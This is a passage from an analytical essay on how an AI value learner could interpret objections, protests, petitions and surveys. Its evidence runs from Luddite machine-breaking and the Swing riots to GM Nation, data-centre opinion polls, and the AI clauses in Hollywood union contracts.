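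Repugnance can also fade. Lending money at interest was once widely repugnant and is now ordinary. Individuals sometimes relent much sooner. When Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people to think of counterexamples to their own protected values, many then allowed exceptions, for instance where the harm was very small or unlikely. So a survey answer of "never" is good evidence that someone objects strongly, but weaker evidence that they would allow no exceptions.

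A fixed objection could also be a sincere value but a poor position to hold. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that refusing to negotiate over AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to see things as moral issues. Although a value learner can work out what someone values without answering that question, its developers can't avoid it when they decide what the system should do about the objection.

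### A weight or a constraint

If a surviving objection is a strong feeling, a learner can encode it as a large negative weight. Let b be the benefit of using AI for some purpose and k the weight of the objection. The person's utility from using it is then

U = b − k

and she accepts it when b is greater than k. If her objection is a protected value, the learner needs a constraint instead. It removes the option from the list before comparing benefits, so no value of b can bring it back.

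The weight and the constraint can be impossible to tell apart from people's choices. Suppose k = 10 and the best AI that a survey describes offers a benefit of 3. In the model of noisy choice with β = 1, someone with the weight refuses 99.9% of the time, and someone with the constraint always refuses. At a benefit of 15, the first person would refuse less than 1% of the time, but few researchers can offer anything that valuable, and participants may not believe a description of it. Refusals usually show only that k is larger than the benefits people have turned down.

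The choice of encoding matters most when small benefits add up. If an AI companion for lonely people gave each of a million users a benefit of 0.001, the total benefit would be 1,000. If the developer simply added everything up, this would outweigh fifty objections of weight 10, which total 500. If the objections were encoded as constraints, the benefits to the million users could not outweigh them. The rule for combining people's preferences must determine whether one person's constraint binds everyone else.

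Constraints are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. A learner that must avoid any chance of breaking a constraint can do almost nothing. Its developers could let it ignore chances below 1%, but ten separate actions with a 0.5% chance each would together carry a 4.9% chance of breaking the constraint. Two constraints can also conflict. A family may believe that a machine should never care for their grandfather and that he should never be left alone, and then find that no human carer is available.

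The usual method for training chatbots favours weights over constraints, because a reward model gives every output a finite score. A large enough gain elsewhere can therefore make up for the penalty for breaking a rule. Developers who want a constraint have to impose it separately, for example by blocking an action whatever its score.

When a learner can't tell whether an objection is a constraint or a weight, it could treat it as a constraint until it has asked the person. Wrongly assuming a constraint withholds a benefit she would have accepted, but she can usually still have it later, whereas wrongly assuming a weight may lead the learner to do something she thinks should never happen. This argument is weaker when waiting is harmful, as it would be for someone who needs treatment soon.

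The learner also has to find out what the constraint forbids. Many people who reject kidney sales accept kidney exchanges, in which two patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. They object to the payment, not to the transfer of the organ. Similarly, the 94% support for AI that assists workers suggests that many people who want a job to stay human object to replacing the worker, not to every use of AI in the job. A learner that recorded "no AI in childcare" might stop a nursery from using AI to plan its staff rota, which the parents may not mind.

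## What a protest or petition tells about people who did not join

A pollster can pick people at random, but people who march or sign a petition choose to take part. They may therefore be unusual, even if all of them are sincere and no improvement in AI would change their minds. A value learner that treated them as typical would probably overestimate how many other people object. The size of the error would depend on why some people joined and others didn't.

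### Who takes part

Protesting takes time, and people who stay at home get the same result as people who go. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are therefore hard to organise, even when their members collectively have a lot to gain. Suppose a data centre would cost 200 nearby households $1,000 each, while its taxes would save 100,000 other households $5 each. The savings would total $500,000 and the costs $200,000, but hardly anyone would spend an evening at a council meeting to save $5, so the council would hear mostly from opponents.

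Olson's argument also implies that turnout can understate opposition. If a data centre adds $5 to everyone's electricity bill and makes its owner millions, the losers have too little at stake to turn up, and the owner can afford to send lawyers. A value learner would have to work out who gains and who loses from a project before it could guess which side's support the turnout overstates.

*The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) cites earlier research showing that being asked by someone you know is one of the main reasons people join protests. Two towns with the same opinions could therefore have protests of very different sizes if opponents in one know more people.

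Turnout also depends on what people expect of each other. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann gives an example in which ten people would each gain 1 unit if at least three of them protested. Each person's cost of protesting is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She finds three outcomes in which nobody would do better by changing plans: everyone with a cost below 0.28 protests, only those with a cost below 0.04 do, or nobody does. At least three people turn up about 57% of the time in the first case and less than 1% of the time in the second, although the ten people want the same thing in both.

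### What a crowd adds to a poll

A protest is still better evidence than a poll of how much people care, because protesters gave something up to be there. Lohmann points out that survey answers change with the wording and order of the questions, and that respondents usually have nothing to gain from answering accurately.

Protesters may also know more than people who did not join. A farmer whose well ran low in the last drought has information about the water supply that most people in a national sample would lack, and a resident who reads the whole planning application may find a mistake in it. If she does, the council can check the application, so it doesn't matter whether she is typical of the town or whether anyone else noticed the mistake.

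### Lohmann's model

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a choice between two policies when nobody knows for certain which is better. Each citizen has some private information about which to choose. A political leader wants that information but sees only how many people take political action.

Suppose a council is deciding on a data centre that may strain the town's water supply. The council expects about 150 residents to protest because they oppose any data centre. Another 200 care enough about water to protest, but only if they have seen signs of trouble. If 70% of these 200 will have seen such signs when the project is a threat, and 30% when it isn't, the council should expect about 290 protesters in the first case and 210 in the second. It can subtract the 150 it expected anyway and refuse the project if more than 100 remain.

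Lohmann uses the term "activist moderates" for people like the 200, and in the model only their protests are informative. The council discounts the 150, whom Lohmann calls extremists, because they would have come either way. That is no reason to give their interests less weight. The rest of the town stays at home. Some residents are nearly indifferent, so protesting isn't worth the trouble. Others want the data centre so much that they keep quiet about any bad signs they have seen.

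The method works badly if the council doesn't know how many extremists to subtract. If the true number typically differs from 150 by about 20 (one standard deviation), the council will make the wrong decision about 3% of the time, compared with about 31% if it typically differs by 80. *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) uses the same idea to measure how informative a protest is. It divides the gap between the two expected turnouts by the amount of noise.

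A protest can be more informative when joining takes effort. If joining is easy and a leader is very reluctant to change policy, even people who have seen no signs of trouble may join to add to the pressure. The leader knows this and learns nothing from the crowd. When joining takes effort, some of those people stay home, which makes the people who still join more credible. Ekmekci and Lauermann find that caring too much about the outcome can backfire for the same reason.

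Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, showed that a protest of any size conveys nothing if each citizen's information is poor enough compared with the leader's bias. Ginzburg (2019), in *Slacktivism*, found that petitions that are easy to sign can fail in a similar way.

In these models, a protest is mostly evidence about facts, such as whether the wells will run dry. The leader also knows roughly how people's preferences vary, which is what a value learner is trying to find out. The learner could use opinion polls to estimate how many people would oppose any data centre, then use the protest to learn what the others have noticed.

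A protest can also change the opinions it seems to measure. Madestam et al. (2013) concluded in *Do political protests matter?* that protests by the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, influenced people's political views as well as revealing them. Turnout was lower where it rained, and the protests there had less political effect later. A poll taken after a large protest is therefore not a fully independent check on how widely the protesters' views are shared.

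### What ten thousand signatures are worth

People who sign the same petition often have the same friends and read the same leaflets, so they may make the same mistakes. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If every pair of n people has correlation ρ, their average answer is only as precise as the average of

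n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. Independent errors tend to cancel out in an average, but shared errors remain.

| Signatures | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 20 |

If the correlation ρ is 0.05, 10,000 signatures carry about as much information about the wider public as 20 independent answers, and the first hundred provide most of it. The equivalent number of independent answers cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or 20 here, however many people sign. The 0.05 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for most petitions.

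Even this overstates a petition's value as evidence, because the formula assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. Nearly everyone who signs a petition against data centres opposes them, so ten thousand completely independent signatures could still be poor evidence of how many supporters live in the same county.

The discount applies only to the signatures as evidence about other people. The petition still shows that 10,000 people object, and a learner that counted them as 20 when adding up everyone's interests would make a serious mistake. The discount doesn't apply to the signers' reasons either, because if the leaflet was right about the water supply, its claim is no less true when 10,000 people repeat it.

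Sharing information can also make protests more useful. *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) reports experiments in which people who could share information within social groups made different decisions about protesting, and policymakers made better choices as a result. Neighbours who discuss an issue before a meeting are less independent, but each of them may know more.

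A random poll of 1,000 people can still measure current opinion if a misleading leaflet has persuaded some respondents, because it has probably persuaded a similar share of the public. But if the aim is to find out whether a data centre will harm the town, the leaflet biases the poll's results too.

### People who reject the question

Economists have a similar problem when they try to price things that nobody sells. In a method called contingent valuation, they ask people how much they would pay for something like a cleaner river. Some people answer zero because they don't care about the river. Others refuse to name a price because they think the polluter should pay, or that nobody should put a price on nature. Economists call these refusals protest responses. *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation* (Frey and Pirscher, 2019) reports that they make up about 20% of answers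 across many studies.

When a survey asks people what they would pay for a cleaner river, some refuse to name a price in protest. Researchers usually delete these refusals, but they disagree about whether they should. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 would pay $20, 20 don't care and would pay nothing, and 20 protest. Deleting the protesters gives an average of $15, and counting them as zeros gives $12. If the cleaner river is actually worth $50 to each protester, the true average is $22, so both estimates are too low. Deleting the refusals also doesn't remove everyone who dislikes the exercise, because some people who name a price share the protesters' beliefs.

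The refusals may partly depend on how researchers ask. Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010) examined 254 samples from 157 studies for possible causes, including the type of question and the proposed form of payment. Someone who refuses to pay a new tax might agree to pay more for water. Other researchers have added a paragraph to their surveys asking people not to protest, which reduced the number of refusals. Having fewer refusals makes the data easier to use, but it doesn't show that the objections were mistaken.

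The same problem arises with data centres. For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), researchers at the University of Virginia surveyed 3,200 American adults. They asked the 2,642 who did not support a local data centre what one-off tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said they would need more than $1 million. A median can include people who refuse any price because it only requires knowing that they are above the middle, while an average would require a made-up number for each of them.

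The prices are also a poor measure of how strongly people object. The median was $10,000 for people in households earning under $75,000 a year and $50,000 for those earning over $150,000. This is probably because $10,000 matters less to the richer group, but a learner that equated price with strength of feeling would conclude that they objected five times as much.

### Britain's debate about genetically modified crops

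A British experiment in 2003 allows a direct comparison between people who chose to join a debate and people who did not. The government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation while it was deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. At least 8,000 people attended more than 600 meetings, according to *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003). Observers counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person.

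The organisers also received 36,557 feedback forms. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) gives the official results, in which 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and only 2% would accept them in any circumstances. The organisers checked 200 of the written comments for signs of a coordinated campaign and found only three with the same text. This rules out mass copying, but the responses could still be correlated, since people can put the same leaflet into their own words. About 22% of respondents had taken no other part in the debate and had received the form from someone else. Their views were no different from those of other respondents, perhaps because people pass forms to friends who agree with them.

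A survey of 1,363 people, representative of the British population, followed almost immediately. In Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The people who had chosen to return forms were a fairly good guide to what worried the public but a very bad guide to what it hoped for. Among those who returned forms, 93% said not enough is known about the long-term effects on health, compared with 85% of the public. But only 13% of them thought GM crops could benefit developing countries, compared with 56% of the public.

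The organisers separately recruited 77 people with no strong involvement in the issue. These recruits formed ten groups, which met twice, with two weeks in between to look into the subject. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the recruits began with more doubts and fewer fixed positions than people in the open debate. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks but also more convinced of some benefits, especially medical ones. Most wanted to delay GM crops, whereas just over half of the participants in the open debate wanted to ban them permanently.

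This suggests that the active participants were more extreme than the public, but that other people might move towards their views after studying the issue. The evidence for the second point is weak. Even a random sample of 77 has a margin of error of about 11 points, and people who discuss a subject together don't give independent answers. Members of these groups also chose their own reading, much of which came from interested parties. Critics wrote to *Nature* to dispute the use of the groups as a check on the open debate, and the organisers later played down that use.

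Meanwhile, opposition to GM food among the wider public fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% after the debate, in surveys with the same wording, mostly because more people took neither side. So the recruited groups may show what people think after studying GM crops, but not how public opinion was changing. Whoever builds a learner has to choose which of the two it should predict.

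An independent evaluation of GM Nation concluded that outright public opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested. It also found public opinion "fragmented", with a lot of ambivalence alongside the opposition, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*.

### Living near a data centre

Critics often accuse people who oppose local projects of wanting the benefits as long as somebody else lives next to the site ("not in my backyard"). There is some evidence of this with data centres. In Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, about 65% of American voters opposed building them in their local area in April 2026, and 73–74% opposed building them near their own homes. Voters were more willing to accept them elsewhere in the country. But opposition was only about nine points higher for sites near home than for the local area, so most of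 it doesn't depend on living next door.

Critics also make nearly the opposite charge, that opponents live too far away to be affected. In *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026), the headline is that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, but the Milltown poll behind it found only that 8% knew of one near their home. Many people may live near one without knowing it, since the article also reports that 38% of Americans live within five miles of one. Bove also seems to give the same 8% for Americans in general, and if that is right, opponents live no farther from data centres than other people do.

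The two charges can't both be true of the same person's objection. Someone who lives 200 miles from the nearest data centre isn't protecting her view or the price of her house, but she may still have a financial interest, because utilities spread some costs over a whole region. In the same poll, 67% of voters cited rising energy bills. Bove reports that wholesale electricity costs have more than doubled in some neighbourhoods with data centres, but that the effect on prices in most of the country has probably been small. A distant opponent is therefore more likely to be wrong about her bill and less likely to know about noise or wells, but distance doesn't make her less informed about AI itself.

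If either selfishness or local knowledge explained most of the opposition, people who live near data centres should view them differently from everyone else. Pew found little difference, according to Axios. But 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas, while two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. The views of city dwellers who have lived near a data centre for years may not predict how people in a farming town will feel about a new one.

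Most people seem to have several reasons for their view. In the National Security Institute survey, 98% of respondents said more than one factor had influenced their view, and nearly 80% said all five listed factors had. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers supplied the list and respondents could easily agree that everything on it mattered. When people answered in their own words, opponents most often mentioned water, resources and the environment, while supporters mentioned jobs, community and the future.

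The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment that compared data centres with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants. The researchers concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge a data centre by their view of the whole AI industry. If so, opponents who live far from a site may be expressing a view about AI that has nothing to do with land. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys suggested that views of AI don't easily explain why opposition has risen. It is also unclear whether data centres are uniquely unpopular. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a poll in which they scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), above petrochemical plants at 0.37.

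### Campaign money

Organisations on both sides pay to influence these opinions. Meta spent more than $6 million on advertisements praising data centres in eight states and Washington, D.C., according to Bove. The American Energy Institute, an energy advocacy group, says that foreign billionaires have given more than $39 million to the movement against data centres, according to Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026). The claim that opponents can be won over may also serve a campaign. Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) describes voters' views as "deeply fluid" and recommends powering data centres with wind and solar, which the group campaigns for.

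Politicians often say that protesters are paid, as Donald Trump did of people who opposed Brett Kavanaugh's appointment to the Supreme Court. In Lohmann's model, paid protesters would be like extremists, because they would turn up regardless of what they knew. If the council in the earlier example knew that a campaign had hired 50 of the 290 protesters, it could subtract those 50 too, which would leave 90 and change its decision.

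Funding a campaign isn't the same as hiring a crowd. A donation that pays for a bus lets people attend who already objected but couldn't get there. A donation that pays for a misleading leaflet creates objections that accurate information might remove, and a misleading advertisement in favour of a data centre might create support in the same way. A learner would need to know what the money bought to decide how much to discount either side.

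## What labour resistance to machines was about

English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century risked being hanged. A campaign can pay people to attend a meeting, but few would take that risk for money, so the workers were probably sincere. It is less clear what they objected to. A worker who fights a machine may value her work as it is. She may have nothing against the machine but expect it to leave her poor, a forecast that events can test. Or she may be willing to accept it and be holding out for better terms.

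A value learner that confused these motives might interpret a demand for higher pay as a love of hand tools, or offer money to someone who wanted to keep her craft. The historical cases are useful because we know what happened to the workers afterwards.

### The Luddites

In March 1811, stocking knitters around Nottingham began breaking into workshops and smashing knitting frames. They signed letters in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed, and became known as Luddites. The attacks spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812 and continued on and off until 1816.

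The stocking frame dated from 1589, and the Nottingham men earned their living on it. They objected to how some employers used it. These employers paid less than the customary rate, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or sold cheap stockings that were cut from wide sheets of knitted fabric and soon came apart at the seams.

In December 1811 the Leeds Mercury described a Luddite raid on a house with six frames. The Luddites broke four and left the two whose owners had not cut wages. If they had hated all frames equally and had run out of time after four, they would have spared those two by chance once in 15 raids, because there are 15 ways to leave two frames out of six. Men who were punishing wage cuts would have spared them nearly every time. If the newspaper's account is accurate, this raid multiplies the odds that the quarrel was about wages, rather than about the frames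 themselves, by almost 15.

Not every attack fits this pattern so clearly. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a reward poster for the men who destroyed three frames in January 1812. The workmen who used those frames certified on the poster that they had never complained, and had no reason to complain, about their master, George Ball, or Francis Braithwaite, the hosier who employed the frames. They may have meant it, but they were hardly free to say anything else, because they depended on Braithwaite for work and he was putting up £125 of the reward.

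The historian Eric Hobsbawm described machine-breaking of this kind as "collective bargaining by riot" in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). Unions were illegal, and knitters scattered among cottages and small workshops could hardly run a strike, but breaking an employer's frames gave him a reason to negotiate. E. P. Thompson argued in "An Army of Redressers", a chapter of *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), that the Luddites were also defending rules about fair prices, apprenticeship and honest goods, which Parliament was abandoning in favour of free markets.

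The knitters' petitions suggest that many wanted more than good pay, whereas Hobsbawm's account implies that they would have made shoddy stockings if the rate was good. In 1812 over 10,000 people signed in support of a bill to regulate the trade, including the quality of its goods. The Commons passed a weakened version and the Lords rejected it. But shoddy stockings also hurt the trade's reputation, so the knitters had reason to oppose them both out of pride in good work and to protect their pay.

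In Yorkshire the Luddites did attack new machines. Croppers were well-paid men who finished woollen cloth by hand, and shearing frames could do much of their work. One threatening letter to a Yorkshire owner of these frames demanded an act of Parliament against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", meaning machines that harmed ordinary people, not all machines. According to Thompson, the croppers' proposals had included bringing the machines in gradually, or taxing machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard to support men who lost their work.

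The croppers' forecast came true quickly. By 1817, according to figures Thompson cites, 1,170 of 3,378 croppers were out of work and another 1,445 had only part-time work, so 77% lacked full-time work. A general slump made those figures worse, but the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire had also grown from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400.

The government sent troops and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and at York in January 1813 it hanged 17 men, according to The National Archives. Luddites swore each other to secrecy because talking could get them killed. *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), edited by Binfield, collects around 200 documents from the disturbances, but many are anonymous, and few Luddites explained themselves under their own names. A learner that relied on what people said openly would have missed the people who objected most.

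### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began a wave of riots that spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking, looting and attacks on the authorities. The riots took their name from "Captain Swing", another invented leader. Rioters often targeted threshing machines, which separate grain from its husk. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of labourers' winter income. A horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of about five.

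In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. Rioting broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of the others.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or bought them in places that were restless for other reasons. So Caprettini and Voth used the soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and in Britain wheat was easier to grow on light soil than on heavy clay. Parishes with light soil therefore got more machines for a reason that had nothing to do with the labourers' mood. After allowing for other differences, such as population density, a parish with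 only heavy soil had 0.033 fewer known machines than a parish with none, and 0.214 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, then

riots caused by each known machine = 0.214 ÷ 0.033 ≈ 6.5

This is far higher than the 0.35 to 0.39 found by simply comparing parishes with more and fewer machines. Much of the gap is probably due to machines missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those (11%) had advertisements mentioning one. If advertisements mentioned 11% of machines everywhere, the two kinds of parish really differed by about 0.3 machines, and each machine caused about 0.7 riots. That is still a lot, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots in all.

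The method fails if soil influenced riots in some other way, for instance by making wheat parishes poorer. Caprettini and Voth found no sign of this in the years before 1830, when parishes with light soil and those with heavy soil had similar levels of unrest and spent similar amounts on poor relief.

They also found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. These results are less secure, because the soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time. But they are what we would expect if labourers were protecting their income. If labourers had hated the machines themselves, having other work nearby should have made less difference.

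The rioters reasonably expected threshing machines to take away winter work. In 1834, winter unemployment was 7.6% in places with the machines and 5.5% elsewhere, while summer unemployment did not differ. The riots also worked better than most, although a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the same scale for years.

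### The handloom weavers

The people who wove cotton at home on handlooms had benefited from earlier machinery. Factory spinning made yarn cheap in the 1780s, and demand for weavers to turn it into cloth soared, as Allen explains in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*. By some accounts, a weaver could then earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Figures in Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) show that weavers' wages had fallen a long way by 1806 and then fell much further.

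| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly wage, in old pence | 240 | 99 |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly wage, in old pence | 121 | 124 |

A parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly earnings would buy. The average across the four fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825. By 1830 the weekly wage had fallen to 75 pence.

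Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in pay, which is convincing for the 1820s and later but less so for the years in the table. Britain had 14,150 power looms in 1820. If each did the work of three handlooms, they replaced about 42,000 weavers, when 240,000 were still at work. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers grew by 30% while their pay was collapsing, so competition among weavers probably caused a large part of the fall. In 1808, when hardly any power looms existed, many weavers asked for a minimum wage, not a ban on machines. After Parliament rejected it, the weavers and townspeople of Royton, near Manchester, described their sufferings in a handbill, which The National Archives also reproduces.

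Many weavers did object to factories. At home they chose their own hours and worked alongside their families. Thompson wrote that going into a mill meant falling in status to a "hand", and Hobsbawm thought tens of thousands of weavers accepted starvation wages to avoid mill work. By 1820 a weaver earned 25 pence a week less than a factory worker, so a learner might infer that each of the 240,000 who stayed at their looms valued independence at 25 pence a week or more.

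Most of the weavers who stayed at their looms did so because no mill would hire them, so their staying doesn't show how much they valued independence. Cotton factories had added only 36,000 jobs since 1806, and owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control.

### What a value learner would have concluded in 1812

A value learner in 1812 that had only a list of broken machines would infer that workers disliked machines, as many people still assume about the Luddites. Adding the machines they spared would correct this for Nottingham, where the pattern suggests that the workers' concern was wages. It would not help much in Yorkshire, because croppers who wanted shearing frames abolished might have smashed the same ones as croppers who wanted them taxed.

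The learner would learn far more from the petitions, since people could use them to name the terms they would accept. But petitioners ask for what they think they can get, in language that those in power might respect. A knitter who wrote to Parliament about the quality of stockings may have cared more about his rent. The learner would do best to use both kinds of evidence, because the petitions suggest what people wanted and the broken frames show which of those wants they took risks for.

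Now suppose the learner waited to see how cloth sold. Britain imported about 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1790s and 300 million in the early 1830s. The learner would rightly infer that people liked cheap cotton. It might also infer that the weavers had been wrong to complain, which doesn't follow. Nobody buying a shirt in 1835 could choose between a Lancashire that had adopted power looms quickly and one that had adopted them slowly and looked after its weavers. Many buyers lived abroad. A weaver earning 75 pence a week had good reason to buy the cheapest shirt, whatever he thought of how it was made.

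### The argument from hindsight

Many people think that because machines made Britain rich, the people who broke them were mistaken, and that people who object to AI are probably making the same mistake. The argument about machines is as old as the riots. In a handbill that The National Archives reproduces, a writer calling himself "An Old Weaver" compared rioting weavers to ferrymen who had rioted against a new bridge, though it saved thousands of people time and money. Project Syndicate (2014) cites Thomas Paine's view that every labour-saving machine is "a blessing to the great family of which we are part".

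The usual reply is that the people who lost and the people who gained were largely different. The bridge, for example, did ruin the ferrymen. Average real wages across the economy hardly rose before the 1820s and grew steadily only from the mid or late 1830s. A cotton weaver who was 30 in 1806 would have been about 60 by then. Cheaper cloth helped him little because clothing was a small part of a family's spending.

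While this was happening, the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying that his opinion had changed considerably. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, though nobody has found a specific moment when it did.

The reply is mostly right about the weavers, but the two groups overlapped. Many handloom weavers were former spinners or had learned the trade because machine-made yarn created so much work, so a weaver who lost his living to the power loom may have owed that living to the spinning machine. Others took up weaving when pay was already falling. Factory owners benefited immediately and the weavers' grandchildren eventually.

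Some objectors were also wrong about their own prospects. Cotton workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but then stopped, because weaving soon grew enough to employ the people the machines had displaced. At least one forecast failed and several came true, so a learner can't tell from how angry people are whether their forecast is correct.

Hindsight can test an objection only against what the objectors predicted. The croppers predicted that they would lose their work, not that Britain would be poor in 1900, so later prosperity doesn't refute them. Being right about their own losses doesn't show that Parliament should have banned shearing frames, since everyone else's gains may have been much larger. And the people who approve of machine-made cloth today grew up with it, so their preferences have adapted to it.

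The long-run gains from the machines also do not show that they had to be introduced on the terms they were. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that owners and governments could choose how factories treated people and whether new machines replaced workers or gave them new tasks. It is hard to prove what different choices would have led to. But the croppers' proposed sixpenny tax would have allowed the machines in, so their later benefits are not an argument against it.

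### Selling consent on the docks

Dockworkers on the US West Coast got the kind of deal the croppers had wanted. In the 1950s their union used work rules, such as weight limits on loads and minimum gang sizes, to slow the spread of labour-saving methods. In 1957 its leaders asked members whether to keep the rules or give them up in return for specific benefits.

Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the dockworkers' union gave up many of its rules. In return, employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and a guaranteed minimum income, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of new methods. Members approved the deal by about two to one. This is strong evidence that most of them had been bargaining, or protecting their income, and did not object to the machines as such.

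The economist Paul Hartman found in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) that the deal also saved employers far more than it cost them. Casual workers and men without full registration had much less protection, so some of the harm fell on people who had no part in the negotiations. Shipping containers then changed the work more than anyone had expected, and in 1971 the dockworkers struck, partly over who would pack the containers.

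The $5 million reflects both what the old way of working was worth to the dockworkers and how much trouble they could cause, so a learner should be careful about using it to measure the first. The handloom weavers might have settled for similar terms, but they couldn't cause enough trouble to force an offer.

### Scandinavian unions and the design of machines

Some workers wanted a say in how machines were designed. In the 1970s, researchers and trade unions in Scandinavia began working together on workplace computer systems, an approach now called participatory design. According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), the unions feared that computers would replace skilled workers or strip the skill from their jobs. The researchers proposed treating a computer as a tool that a skilled worker controls rather than a system the worker has to fit into.

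Money would not have met this objection, because the workers wanted to keep using their judgment. They also knew things about the job that the designers did not, so some of their objections identified mistakes in the design. Elmqvist and colleagues cite early work in the field for the claim that workers resisted less when they had influence over how employers introduced technology, but that claim comes from people who helped create the approach. Workers may also resist less because their employer has already decided to go ahead and left them only the details to decide.

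The same problem affects AI. Elmqvist and colleagues describe an analysis that found most attempts to involve people in AI projects come after developers have made the main design decisions. Like a rater comparing two chatbot answers, a nurse consulted at that stage can say how an AI system should display a patient's notes, but it's usually too late for her to say the ward shouldn't have it.

### Hollywood's AI clauses

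Before their 2023 strike, Hollywood's screenwriters proposed that studios should not use AI to write or rewrite their material. The studios refused and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. The writers later won much of what they had asked for. Under the new contract, as described in the Writers Guild of America East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* (2023), AI cannot count as a writer. Studios must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material and cannot require them to use AI, but a writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.

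The contract also removes much of what a studio could save by using AI. WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that a studio can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats that person as the script's first writer. This rule fits an objection about pay. John Rogers, a guild board member, raised a different objection in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms in WGA Deal Set Guardrails for the Industry*: "AI generated work is not creative work." The clauses satisfy both objections, so a learner could not tell from them how many writers shared Rogers's view. The permission to use AI suggests that the guild as a whole was not trying to keep it out of writing altogether.

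The 2026 renewals kept and extended this approach. The writers' new contract, which runs to May 2030, preserves the 2023 terms (WGA 2026). Studios must now notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment, but the provision does not guarantee a share of the money.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won more detailed changes, which appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Several concern digital replicas, computer-made copies of an actor's voice or likeness. For films that start shooting from July 2027, studios will need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. The old contract let them do this without asking. Studios also cannot use a replica during a strike if its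 use requires the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. This clause protects actors' bargaining position in later disputes as well as their likeness, because actors have little to bargain with if they can't withhold their labour.

The union also wanted to discourage studios from using synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that look human but are not copies of anyone. People expected it to propose that studios pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, studio sources called this a nonstarter. The studios instead agreed to use a synthetic performer in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value", and only after notifying the union and bargaining. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so arbitrators may have to.

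Members approved both contracts by large majorities, but the votes are poor evidence of what they think of AI. Writers voted 4,282 to 456 for a package in which health insurance was a key issue. Only 19.25% of eligible actors returned a ballot, and 91.42% of those voted yes, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. That means about 18% of eligible actors voted in favour. Neither ballot let members accept the pay but reject the AI terms.

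### What workers want now

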